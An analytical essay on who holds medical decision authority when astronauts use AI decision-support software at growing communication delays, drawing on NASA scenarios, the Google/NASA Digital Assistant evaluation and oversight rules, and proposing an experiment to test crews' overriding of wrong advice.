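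The article also requires authority only for the person the hospital assigns to oversight. If that person is the physician, the hospital could comply and still leave the bedside nurse without the right to stop the insulin.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the hospital controls many of its causes, such as workload and time pressure. A provider could add an on-screen warning telling physicians not to rely too much on the software, but such a general warning would probably not help much.

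*EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, suggests evidence a reviewer might request to check that each of these abilities exists in practice. For overriding, the evidence is an override that the overseer can reach and the system logs. The guide counts an override as a failure if the overseer must first escalate the case to someone else, or if nobody records it. A hospital could test this before 2028 by introducing a deliberately wrong order during an ordinary shift in a simulated ward and timing how long staff take to notice the error, reject the order and stop the dose.

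## Who decides in spaceflight medicine as communication delay grows

These rules assume that a clinician who wants to overrule the software can reach the patient. For astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS), nearly all the clinicians are on Earth. NASA assigns each mission a flight surgeon, the physician in mission control who directs the crew's medical care. *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system* (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023) explains that the flight surgeon talks privately with each astronaut every week and guides the crew through procedures when problems arise. A biomedical engineer at the next console monitors the incoming data, and specialists in fields from dentistry to psychology provide backup. On board, one astronaut serves as crew medical officer (CMO). The CMO is a physician if the crew includes one, but more often is a non-physician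 with about 40 hours of medical training.

Crew medical officers (CMOs) can manage with little training because help is close. Levin, Steller and colleagues (2023) note in *Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)* that the flight surgeon can consult a specialist within minutes and that a sick astronaut can be back on Earth in less than 24 hours. For *Assessing Crew Medical Officer Preparedness for International Space Station Missions*, LaBarbera, El-Khoury and colleagues interviewed ten former CMOs, who saw their role as a "healthcare extender" for the flight surgeons. They felt adequately prepared for the ISS, where someone else makes most of the difficult decisions, but for more distant missions they wanted a physician as CMO and more rigorous training for the whole crew.

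### The early return of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, the station's commander, Mike Fincke, was eating dinner when he suddenly lost the ability to speak for about 20 minutes, according to Spaceflight Now's *Mike Fincke, a 30-year astronaut with experience across four spacecraft, retires* (2026). His crewmates responded at once and asked the flight surgeons for help. In a statement NASA (2026) released at his request, Fincke credits both groups with stabilising him quickly. PBS's *He suddenly couldn't speak in space* (2026) reports that doctors still didn't know the cause in late March.

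NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, decided to bring Crew-11 home early. He said he first consulted JD Polk, the agency's chief health and medical officer, and other leaders (*NASA Decides to Bring Crew-11 Home Early, But Not an Emergency*, 2026). Polk wanted tests that the station isn't equipped for, and thought there was "lingering risk" without them (IBTimes UK, *NASA Opts To Err On The Side Of Caution*, 2026). The decision also applied to three other astronauts, because the four shared one capsule and had no other way home (WUSF, *Space station crew prepares for NASA's first medical evacuation*, 2026).

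The crew handled the first few seconds of the episode, the flight surgeons guided the treatment, and the head of the agency decided what to do next. On the way to Mars, a crew would have to respond just as quickly, but the flight surgeons' first advice might arrive after the episode had ended, and no one could return to Earth for tests.

### What changes with distance

The table uses Levin and colleagues' figures.

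| | ISS | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reply from Earth | Real-time conversation | Up to 10 seconds | Up to 40 minutes |
| Time to evacuate a patient | Less than 24 hours | Up to 2 weeks | As long as the mission itself |
| New supplies | Regular | Much less frequent | Almost impossible |

A physician on Earth can still help with urgent decisions on the Moon, although a ten-second lag makes it harder to talk someone through a procedure. A Mars crew can't have a conversation with Earth. In one of NASA's planning scenarios, an astronaut with back pain answers eight questions that narrow down the diagnosis. If a flight surgeon asked them one at a time with a delay of 20 minutes each way, collecting the answers would take more than five hours. Sending the questions in two batches of four would cut this to 80 minutes, but the physician would have to guess which questions would matter.

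Contact can also fail completely because of the planets' alignment, solar activity or broken equipment. Even when the link works, it may be too slow to send scans and video in time to be useful. Some important drugs expire before a Mars mission would end.

Some emergencies need treatment before even one reply could arrive from Earth. In *Basic principles and concept design of a real-time clinical decision support system* (Garcia-Gomez, 2021), three emergency doctors classified 100 conditions that might occur on an exploration mission. The number they judged could arise suddenly, threaten life and need attention within 15 minutes ranged from 14 to 32, depending on the doctor. All three agreed on only eight, including cardiac arrest, seizures and chest injury. The communication delay varies as the planets move, so the same injury might leave time for advice from Earth in one month but not in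 another.

Levin and colleagues define Earth-independent medical operations as the "transition of medical primacy from terrestrial to space-based assets". People on Earth would still handle screening, planning and prevention, and give specialist advice. But "assets" can include software as well as astronauts, so the definition doesn't specify how to divide the transferred authority between the CMO and the software.

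### Levels of care and the 2021 design

NASA's crew health standard once sorted missions by level of care, from 0 to V. Level IV covered Earth-orbit missions of more than 30 days, and lunar or planetary missions of 30 to 210 days. Level V covered longer lunar and planetary missions. According to Levin and colleagues, Level V required caregivers with training equivalent to a physician's. It also required a policy for ending care that was futile or that endangered healthy crew members.

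NASA's *Exploration Medical Capability Clinical Decision Support System Concept of Operations* (2021) describes what software should do at these two levels. At level IV, the software would analyse heart tracings, track vital signs and guide the crew through procedures, but scans would apparently go to Earth for interpretation. At level V, it could interpret scans itself, and the crew would have some autonomy over decisions that can't wait.

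The design separates the software into layers. A data layer gathers health records, laboratory results, images and sensor readings. A data management layer checks them for errors and converts them to a common format. A decision support layer applies medical knowledge, rules and statistical models to produce diagnoses and recommendations, which the crew sees through the user interface. Engineers can replace a model in one layer without rebuilding the others, and can send updates during the flight, but the crew may then be relying on software that behaves differently from the version they trained with. The whole system must run without the internet, on a computer about as powerful as a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

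The document is less clear about authority. It assumes that the system "will be capable of autonomous decision making", but in most of its scenarios the CMO approves the treatment. In the back-pain scenario, the software suggests painkillers, fluids and an ultrasound, and the CMO agrees. It also suggests an alpha-blocker, a drug that can help a kidney stone pass, but the CMO withholds it until the ultrasound is done and a reply has arrived from Earth.

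Before the laboratory tests, the software gives a 65% chance of a kidney stone and a 70% chance of pancreatitis. NASA explains that each number separately measures how well the symptoms match one disease, so the numbers don't have to add up to 100%. A CMO with 40 hours of training could easily mistake them for calibrated probabilities.

In 2022, NASA replaced the levels of care in its standard with a risk assessment for each mission. Levin and colleagues criticise the old levels for relying mainly on mission length, which put a long stay on the Moon in the same category as a trip to Mars. The new method simulates thousands of missions to estimate which illnesses will occur and which equipment would reduce the risk most. This helps planners decide what to pack and how to train the crew, but it doesn't specify who may overrule whom.

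Such estimates can also be far off. NASA's models predicted a medical evacuation from the ISS about every three years, or roughly eight in 25 years, but the one in January was the first. Careful astronaut selection and good ground support may have prevented some of the predicted evacuations.

### From a bruise to a collapsed lung

Russell and colleagues illustrate their proposed system with an invented case in which failed exercise equipment hits an astronaut in the chest.

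| Stage | What the software does | What the CMO does | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the blow | Asks about symptoms, detects a fast heart rate and estimates a low risk of heart disease; gives medical data priority for transmission and alerts mission control by itself | Takes a heart tracing and records a bruise | Receives the alert |
| First diagnosis | Infers a bruised chest wall; recommends a painkiller, a cold pack and a blood test for heart damage; advises against repeating the test, to save supplies | Draws the blood and runs the test | The flight surgeon and a cardiologist review the tracing and agree with the plan |
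| Thirty minutes later | Learns that the patient is short of breath and detects falling oxygen; switches to emergency mode by itself; recommends oxygen and a lung ultrasound | Follows the software's guidance through both | The flight surgeon calls in a trauma team |
| After the ultrasound | Infers a collapsed lung; suspends the patient's duties by itself; tells the CMO to wait for Earth and meanwhile learn two procedures for draining air from the chest | Waits for advice | The trauma team recommends pure oxygen for 48 hours and repeated ultrasounds |
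| Two days later | Closes the case and stores the data | Has checked the patient at intervals | The flight surgeon clears the patient for limited duty |

The CMO could presumably refuse any of the recommendations, but in the story never refuses or changes one. Russell and colleagues wrote the case to show how a crew could manage more independently, yet people on the ground still have the final say on the two most important decisions, how to treat the collapsed lung and when the patient can return to work.

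This works only because the patient can wait. If air keeps building up in the chest, it can press on the heart and kill within minutes unless someone lets it out with a needle. The CMO has been learning this procedure, but the case doesn't specify who would decide to use it. The obvious solution is for the flight surgeon to approve the conditions before launch, much as a clinician sets the dose limits for an insulin app. The CMO could then act as soon as the patient met them.

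The ground's approval may also arrive too late to be of much use. With a 20-minute delay each way and 10 minutes for review, a heart tracing sent 10 minutes after the accident would get a reply at minute 60. By the time the crew received approval to treat a bruise, the patient could already be short of breath.

The software also makes other decisions that are easy to overlook. Hospitals commonly repeat the blood test for heart damage, because the result can take hours to become abnormal. Here the software recommends against a second test to save supplies, a choice that balances this patient's safety against what the crew might need later. It also suspends the patient's duties without anyone's approval, which is A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Nobody would object in this case, but they might if the patient were the only person trained for an urgent repair.

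Russell and colleagues expect that, without the software, the crew medical officer (CMO) would spend time searching through protocols and records and might skip an important test. Advice from Earth could then take 45 minutes to several hours to arrive. When it came, the CMO would have to stop treating the patient and choose whether to follow the advice, the protocol or a combination of the two.

### When the crew medical officer is the patient

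NASA's 2021 document describes a scenario in orbit around Mars, with a 20-minute communication delay each way. The crew medical officer faints on the treadmill with a fast, irregular heartbeat. A crewmate trained as an emergency medical technician arrives and asks the software what to do.

The software guides him through checking her airway, breathing and pulse, but he isn't sure he can feel a pulse. It tells him to secure her to the medical bench and attach the electrodes. It then selects the treatment, warns him to stand clear and delivers an electric shock. Nobody authorises the shock, and people on Earth learn of it afterwards.

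This is probably the right arrangement for those few minutes. A reply from Earth would take at least 40 minutes, and approval from someone who can't find the pulse would add little protection. He should still be able to stop the shock, since he might notice a loose electrode or someone touching the patient.

Once the CMO wakes up, she may be the person on board best able to judge the next step. In the script, the software recommends metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, and checks whether she can swallow a pill, but not whether she agrees to take it. Her thinking may be impaired after fainting, but someone should at least explain the treatment and ask her. The flight surgeon later clears her for work but bars her from spacewalks and tasks critical to the vehicle until a heart check a month later.

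The scenario also shows how a bad record could mislead doctors on Earth. The crewmate gives her 50 mg of metoprolol, but the transcript sent to the flight surgeon says 5 mg. The transcript also gives the rhythm as "VFib", which the document's list of abbreviations defines as ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest. The software had detected atrial fibrillation, which is usually much less dangerous. These are presumably drafting errors, but on a real mission a cardiologist would be planning further treatment from that transcript.

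Levin and colleagues say a mission can prepare for the CMO falling ill either by training a second crew member to a similar standard or by carrying software that can support the others almost autonomously. A trained backup could question the software as well as follow it, but the training would take time from other work. Rajput, Mayor and colleagues (2023), in *Medical ethics of long-duration spaceflight*, want the mission to name the CMO's successor in advance.

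### When advice from Earth contradicts the software

In one scenario, the patient with the collapsed lung gets worse. The CMO sends the ultrasound to Earth 55 minutes after the accident. At minute 95, the patient's oxygen level and blood pressure fall, and the software recommends using the needle. Ten minutes later, a message arrives from the trauma team advising oxygen and more ultrasounds.

The trauma team wrote its advice before it could have known about the fall in blood pressure, so it may not disagree with the software. News of the fall reaches Earth at minute 115, and a new reply can't reach the crew until about minute 145. If the CMO follows whichever advice arrived last, the patient could die while the crew carries out a plan for an earlier stage of the injury.

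But if the software and the trauma team have the same information and the patient is stable, the CMO should usually follow the specialists. An experienced radiologist could recognise, for example, that the software had mistaken the effect of a badly positioned ultrasound probe for a collapsed lung. So that the CMO can tell whether the information is the same, every message from Earth needs to state which data it is based on and when the crew sent them.

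Physicians on Earth can also write advice that allows for changes in the patient's condition. The trauma team could recommend oxygen, but tell the CMO to use the needle at once if the patient's blood pressure fell below a stated level. The CMO would still have to judge whether the reading was accurate, since a loose cuff can produce a reading that looks like a sudden drop.

Garcia-Gomez proposes software called MEDEA that would predict how long treatment could safely be delayed. Depending on that estimate, the crew would wait for mission control or act immediately. This is sensible, but it gives the software considerable influence over who decides. If MEDEA wrongly estimated that a patient had ten minutes, mission control would have no say in treatment, and if it wrongly estimated three hours, the crew medical officer might wait too long. The crew needs to see this estimate separately from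 the diagnosis and be able to reject it.

### When treatment would use up scarce supplies

In an example from Rajput and colleagues, treating one astronaut with antibiotics could use up the supply and leave none for a crewmate who later becomes dangerously ill.

Suppose the ship has one course of a strong antibiotic left, and a sick astronaut has a 10% risk of dying without it and 2% with it. There is a 30% chance that another crew member will later get a worse infection, with a 50% risk of death without the drug and 10% with it. Using the drug now lowers expected deaths by 0.08, while saving it lowers them by 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4), so the calculation favours saving it. If the chance of a later infection were below 20%, the calculation would favour treating the current patient.

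All these numbers are invented, and a real crew wouldn't have much better ones, because nobody has flown to Mars. The current patient is already ill, while the later illness may never happen, which seems a good reason not to withhold a drug when the calculation is close.

Garcia-Gomez wants MEDEA to follow NASA's order of priorities, which puts the vehicle's survival first, then the crew's health and safety, mission success, and the payload. That order helps if treatment would endanger the ship, but it doesn't help here because both people belong to the crew.

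In NASA's back-pain scenario, the software considers the remaining stock and predicted needs before it recommends a drug. If it showed only a recommendation for the milder drug, the crew would not see that supplies had influenced the choice, and the crew medical officer (CMO) might believe that the milder drug was the best treatment for the patient. The CMO should therefore be able to see what the software would have recommended if supplies were unlimited.

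### The commander, privacy and consent

Rajput and colleagues write that medical decisions would typically involve the CMO, the commander and the flight surgeon. They want the chain of command established in advance for each mission and adjusted to the phase of the flight and the kind of care. They expect the crew to have ultimate authority over decisions on long missions, but they don't specify who should prevail if the CMO and the commander disagree.

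The CMO could reasonably decide on treatment, and the commander on matters that affect everyone, such as work assignments and the use of the last supplies. The CMO's main duty is to the patient, so it is unfair to ask the CMO alone to withhold a drug for someone else's sake. But the commander may have no medical training and would then depend heavily on the CMO's or the software's account of the risks.

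The commander can also be the patient, as Fincke was. In another NASA scenario, the software notices that an astronaut is making mistakes on a safety-critical task after about four hours' sleep. The CMO and the commander agree to assign him a helper. The document twice calls the tired astronaut "the commander", apparently by mistake. If he were the commander, the CMO would be asking a tired patient to decide whether he was fit to work. A crew needs a rule that passes this decision to someone else when the commander is the patient.

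The same scenario raises privacy problems. The software examines the astronaut's sleep, memory scores and facial expressions, then alerts the CMO and the ground. In a different scenario, it monitors conversations in the cabin and identifies one astronaut who is involved in most of the arguments. NASA could keep Fincke's name from the public in January, but his crewmates had seen what happened. A crew of four living together for years would have even less privacy.

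Rajput and colleagues base confidentiality on a person's right to control information about herself, but accept that the safety of the crew may sometimes justify breaking it. They also point out that an astronaut might hide an illness to avoid delaying a spacewalk. Constant monitoring makes an illness harder to hide, but astronauts have more reason to take off a sensor or lie about a symptom if the software can remove them from duty automatically. The commander would usually need to know only that someone is unfit for a spacewalk and for how long, but would need the diagnosis if the illness were contagious or came from a fault in the cabin air.

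Before launch, astronauts can consent to monitoring, to emergency treatment if they are unconscious and to rules for sharing supplies, but they can't meaningfully consent to every treatment for illnesses nobody has yet seen in space. Rajput and colleagues consider an astronaut who is badly injured on a spacewalk and refuses an amputation. They argue that her refusal could endanger the rest of the crew, and that an ethical framework should treat the crew as a single unit.

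This doesn't seem enough to justify operating on someone who understands the risk and refuses. The commander can relieve her of her duties without forcing surgery, and the CMO can offer other treatment. But with only four people on board, the others may struggle to both do her work and look after her.

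## What tests of spaceflight decision support have found

In NASA's planning scenarios, and in the case of the astronaut with the chest injury, the crew hardly ever rejects the software's recommendations. It is much less clear how a real crew would perform with such software. Researchers have tested parts of this combination separately, on Earth. They have simulated how medical skill affects mission risk, watched people handle emergencies without decision support, and examined one piece of software on three cases. Research on astronauts and software together has so far been mostly about design.

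### A simulation of mission risk

Russell and colleagues used NASA's method of simulating medical risk to estimate how much a crew's skill matters on a 26-month mission. They graded skill from 0 to 5: no medical training, emergency medical technician, paramedic, emergency nurse, newly graduated doctor and experienced physician. They graded cognitive skills, such as diagnosis, separately from procedural ones, such as inserting a breathing tube. In the simulation, the crew's highest level of each skill limits how well it can treat a patient.

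With cognitive and procedural skill both at level 1, roughly what a crew medical officer on the space station has now, the simulated mission had up to three deaths. With both at level 5, deaths fell by at least 34%, which would leave about two of the three. Cognitive skill made more difference than procedural skill, which is encouraging for software because it can suggest a diagnosis more easily than it can help with the physical part of a procedure.

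However, Russell and colleagues assumed the gain in skill. They raised the crew from level 1 to level 5 in the model and reasoned that software would reduce deaths if it could do the same for a real crew. The 34% is therefore an estimate of the benefit of experienced physicians' skills on such a mission. Software would achieve it only by making someone with 40 hours of training as capable as an experienced physician, in procedures as well as diagnosis, and the simulation provides no evidence that it can.

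The article also doesn't describe any allowance for harmful advice. If software misreads a scan and the CMO puts a needle into the chest of a patient with healthy lungs, the patient may be worse off than without the software. Russell and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and note that the clinical and operational validity of their approach had "yet to be peer reviewed".

Their target for software is also ambiguous. They conclude that substantially lower risk requires cognitive skill "above level 3, i.e., medical school graduate". This seems to put the graduate at level 3, but their table puts an emergency nurse at level 3 and the graduate at level 4. They may have meant that a graduate is the first level above 3, which would fit the table. Depending on the reading, the software has to bring the crew up to the standard of a new doctor or above it.

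### People without decision support

NASA's old requirement for a physician CMO on missions longer than 210 days was based on expert opinion, so McCarroll (2017) tested it with 20 stand-ins for astronauts. Ten were physicians who had been administrators for more than two years and did less than eight hours of clinical work a week. They were chosen because most physician astronauts also no longer see patients every day. The other ten had advanced degrees in science, engineering or mathematics and no medical training.

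Each participant treated four mannequins in a simulated hospital emergency department, with up to 15 minutes for each. A nurse carried out their orders, and test results arrived without an interpretation. The patients got worse quickly without the right treatment. The one with a collapsed lung, for instance, lost his pulse unless the participant released the trapped air within six minutes. Raters who didn't know each participant's group scored medical judgement out of 16 and classified each patient's outcome.

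| Simulated illness | Physicians: average score | Physicians: deaths in 10 cases | Non-physicians: average score | Non-physicians: deaths in 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed gallbladder | 13.0 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Kidney stone | 12.3 | 2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Heart attack | 12.1 | 4 | 4.9 | 10 |
| Collapsed lung | 13.5 | 1 | 5.3 | 9 |

Of the non-physicians' 40 patients, 39 died and the other survived with a loss of function. The physicians stabilised 21 patients, while another 10 survived with a loss of function and 9 died. The non-physicians also reported a much heavier workload.

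This comparison exaggerates the difference between real physician and non-physician CMOs. A non-physician astronaut gets 40 to 70 hours of medical training before a mission, whereas the participants got one practice case. The raters could probably also guess from watching which participants were physicians. The physicians' results may be more useful for planning a Mars mission, because the physicians lost almost a quarter of their patients in a fully equipped emergency department. A physician whose skills fade during years of other work may also need decision support.

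Yule, Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Crew Autonomy During Simulated Medical Event Management*, studied sixteen three-person crews, each of which dealt with four medical events in an immersive spacecraft simulator. The researchers randomly assigned the crews to work with or without a flight surgeon at mission control, then assessed them from video recordings.

Crews with a flight surgeon gave better care, completed more of the tasks on the medical checklists and exchanged information better. They also reported less mental strain and time pressure, although heart-rate and brain-activity measures of mental effort did not differ significantly. They did not treat patients significantly faster, but a study of 16 crews could easily miss a moderate difference.

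Yule and colleagues conclude that checklists are "necessary but not sufficient" for a crew that has to manage without real-time support. Their results are better evidence that checklists are insufficient than that they are necessary, because the experiment varied the flight surgeon's support and not the checklists. It also compared immediate help with none, whereas a Mars crew would get help late. Late advice could be nearly as good as a live conversation for an illness that develops slowly, but it could be worse than no advice if the crew postpones urgent treatment to wait for it.

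### The Digital Assistant and its examination

NASA and Google have built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a tool to help astronauts diagnose and treat illness when they can't reach a doctor. Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, calls it a proof of concept to support a crew medical officer or flight surgeon. The most detailed account of its testing is a set of NASA slides, *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025). The version tested used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and worked through the patient's history, a physical examination, the possible diagnoses and tests, and a plan of care.

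Medical schools use this kind of examination to assess students. The student sees a simulated patient, and examiners mark each part of the consultation. In the Digital Assistant's test, a volunteer played the CMO, and three physicians, one of them also an astronaut, marked the assistant's performance on three cases. It scored 74% for flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury.

Nelson and colleagues present these numbers as examination scores, but CIOTechOutlook's *NASA, Google Build AI Medical Assistant for Deep-Space Missions* describes them as diagnostic accuracy. Liberal.gr's *Η NASA και η Google αναπτύσσουν έναν ιατρικό βοηθό Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* reports that the assessment and treatment plan for flank pain were 74% likely to be correct, although it explains that the raters also marked history-taking and clinical reasoning.

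There was only one case of flank pain, so the result can't show how often the tool diagnoses it correctly. A tool could score 74% by identifying a kidney stone but proposing the wrong painkiller, or by asking excellent questions but missing the stone. Three cases can't establish reliability either, though Kelly writes that early results "showed promise for reliable diagnoses". Even if the tool had diagnosed all three correctly, its true error rate could be above 60%.

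Nelson and colleagues add in their abstract that the tool scored higher on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had trouble with complex cases. The weakness in treatment is worrying because a crew with little training might not recognise a bad plan. Neither the slides nor the abstract reports how the volunteer would have done without the tool, so the examination doesn't show whether it helped.

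The physicians' marks may also have agreed less than they appear to. Two raters' marks had a correlation of 0.9996, and each of the two had a correlation of about 0.75 with the third. Nelson and colleagues call this strong agreement, but correlation only measures whether marks rise and fall together. If one rater gave the three cases 50, 56 and 64 and another gave them 80, 86 and 94, the correlation would be perfect even though they disagreed by 30 points on every case.

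It is also unclear how far the scores apply to software that could fly. The slides list three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers), but don't give separate scores for each. Stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, the smallest would need about 4 GB and the largest about 200 GB. NASA's 2021 design assumed a computer with about 8 GB of memory. If the scores came from the largest model, a crew might have to use a much weaker one. Nelson and colleagues also list as a lesson that the prompt is "EVERYthing", so changing the prompt would be a good reason to repeat the examination.

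### Ultrasound, offline use and a robot

NASA has since connected the Digital Assistant to a Butterfly iQ3, a handheld ultrasound probe, during a simulated space mission (Le, 2026, *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology*). According to Le, this demonstrated real-time diagnosis and reduced the need for help from Earth. NASA is also arranging to use data from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, to improve the tool's advice.

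Le does not report the number of scans or participants, or any comparison with an expert's reading of the same images. The demonstration therefore shows that the parts can work together, but not how often a crew would get the right answer, which depends on the person holding the probe as well as the software. If novices obtained a usable image in 80% of attempts and the software read 90% of those correctly, 72% of attempts would produce a correct reading.

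Tarre (2026) reported in June, in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, that NASA's Johnson Space Center was testing a version of the assistant that needs no connection to Earth. It runs on RamaLama, an open-source tool backed by the software company Red Hat. A Mars crew would certainly need an assistant that works offline, but working offline doesn't make its advice more accurate.

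The latest extension is a robot that, according to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor*, could fetch an ultrasound machine for an astronaut with severe back pain and help position the equipment, while the CMO interprets the images and decides on treatment. In early laboratory trials, it found and moved a medical bag 85% of the time. The crew would keep authority over diagnosis and treatment, but they would need to know quickly when the robot had failed to bring the bag.

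### Interfaces designed around trust

How astronauts would work with such software has been the subject of design research. Wojdecka and Platt, in *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams*, interviewed 25 experts in fields such as astronaut training, space medicine and engineering, then developed an interface called ExMEDI in workshops. They distinguish three directions of trust:

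- The astronaut's trust in the software is her readiness to follow its advice, given what she knows about its performance.
- The software's "trust" in the astronaut is its estimate of how well she can do a task, based on signs such as stress or a lack of oxygen.
- The software's "self-trust" is its confidence in its own data and model.

ExMEDI would display the last of these as coloured areas. For each possible diagnosis, one colour shows the risk, which combines how likely the illness is with how serious it would be. A second shows the uncertainty about it, and a third shows how much of that uncertainty onboard tests could remove. This seems useful when supplies are short, because the crew could see whether another blood test could tell them much before using one up. The treatment screen would show how each option affects the remaining stock, so a crew could tell when scarcity had influenced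 a recommendation.

The software's estimate of the astronaut affects authority more than her trust in the software does. If the estimate falls, ExMEDI offers her fewer options or just gives instructions, though she can switch back to the detailed view. This resembles a cockpit display that removes clutter during an emergency landing, and it may well help someone in pain or short of time. But the estimate could be wrong. A tired and upset CMO may still be right to doubt a diagnosis, and the simplified screen could hide the alternative she has in mind.

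*Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight* (Wojdecka, Balint and Platt, 2025) describes two of the scenarios that experts acted out in these workshops. In one, a severely sleep-deprived astronaut becomes confused but refuses to discuss it, and the software alerts the medical officer and the doctors on Earth. In the other, an astronaut feels sharp hip pain while walking on Mars. The software simplifies its display, gives a painkiller and notifies the crew. It later guides the medical officer through an ultrasound.

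When the software gives the painkiller, it carries out a treatment, which goes well beyond changing a display. Wojdecka and colleagues propose that crews agree before launch on when the software should involve other people, which would help in the first scenario. The second scenario needs a similar agreement about which drugs the software may give and in what doses. Wojdecka and colleagues also recommend that the software show what went wrong after a mistake, such as a disagreement between two sensors, so that the crew can decide how much to rely on it afterwards.

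None of these studies tested performance. The role-plays deliberately set clinical accuracy aside, and some used "Condition A and B" instead of a diagnosis. They were a sensible way to find out what astronauts might want and where conflicts could arise. But without right and wrong answers, researchers can't tell whether a display makes people trust software more only when it is right or regardless of whether it is right.

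### A test of shared authority

To measure how well a crew shares decisions with software and with Earth, researchers would have to test all three together. There are too few astronauts, so the experiment would need stand-ins. Komorowski and Fleming (2015) set a precedent in *Intubation after rapid sequence induction performed by non-medical personnel*, a pilot study in a Mars-like setting in which people with no medical training tried to insert a breathing tube without help.

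Suppose researchers recruit 60 crews of four. In each crew, one person gets 40 hours of medical training and the others learn first aid. The researchers randomly assign 20 crews to each of three arrangements:

1. The crew has checklists and delayed advice from physicians on Earth.
2. The crew also has software that recommends actions, and the CMO must authorise each one.
3. The crew has the same software, but it may take some actions itself, such as starting oxygen, within limits that a flight surgeon approved beforehand.

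Over several days, each crew treats 12 simulated patients, one of whom is the crew medical officer (CMO). Messages between the crew and the physicians take 20 minutes each way. The physicians see only what the crew has sent and state in each reply which data they used. In the two groups with software, the researchers control when its advice is wrong.

| Cases per crew | Software | Advice from Earth | What the crew should do |
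|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Right | Right | Follow the advice, without waiting for Earth if the case is urgent |
| 1 | Wrong | Right, and arrives in time | Override the software |
| 1 | Right | Out of date, because the patient has got worse | Follow the software |
| 1 | Wrong | Arrives too late | Override the software without help |

A crew that always obeyed the software would fail the second and fourth kinds of case, and a crew that always waited for Earth would fail the third and fourth. Researchers could therefore tell from the pattern of failures, but not from a single accuracy score, whether crews were judging the advice or following a fixed rule. In some cases of the third kind, a wrong recommendation would already be taking effect, so researchers would also measure how long the crew took to stop it.

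The wrong advice should resemble mistakes the software makes, such as confusing a badly placed probe with a collapsed lung. Each case should come with right advice for some crews and wrong advice for others, so that errors caused by a difficult case aren't attributed to the advice. The group without software would show how often crews make the same mistakes unaided, a comparison that some hospital trials of wrong advice lacked.

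Researchers could record whether each patient was stabilised, lost function or died, as McCarroll did. They would also need a way to score teamwork. Robertson (2020) noted that no valid framework then existed for assessing how astronaut crews behave in medical events, so scoring teamwork might need a separate study.

The results would show how accurate the software has to be. Suppose right advice lowers the share of patients who die by 10 percentage points compared with no software, and wrong advice raises it by 40. If the software is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, it saves lives overall when

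(1 − *e*) × 10 > *e* × 40

This is true as long as the software is wrong in fewer than 20% of cases. To find out whether it is, NASA would need to test the software on hundreds of cases instead of three. The crews' experiment can't be used to estimate the software's error rate, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong.

Sixty crews would be nearly four times as many as Yule and colleagues studied, but still a small sample. With one case of the last kind per crew, each group would provide only 20 such cases. If half of the crews in a group overrode the software, the true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Giving each crew more wrong recommendations would provide more data, but crews might then learn to distrust software that they would trust on a real mission. Crews may also check the software's advice less carefully after two years of good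 advice than after a few days.

The experiment should also test the decision records. *Building AI-Ready Data Systems for Space Life Sciences* (Costes, Garcia Busto and colleagues, 2026) lists auditable records of how an agent reached its conclusions as a requirement for using agents in space biology. The record of a medical decision in space would need everything in a hospital's decision record, plus the time of each message to and from Earth and the data behind each piece of advice.

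After the simulation, reviewers who hadn't watched it would use only the records to work out who had made each decision, what that person knew and whether the advice had been wrong. The researchers would then compare their answers with the video and the list of planted errors. Suppose a crew medical officer ignored advice from Earth because the patient's blood pressure had fallen since the crew sent its data. If the reviewers concluded only that she had disobeyed the flight surgeon, the records would have left out the reason for her decision.
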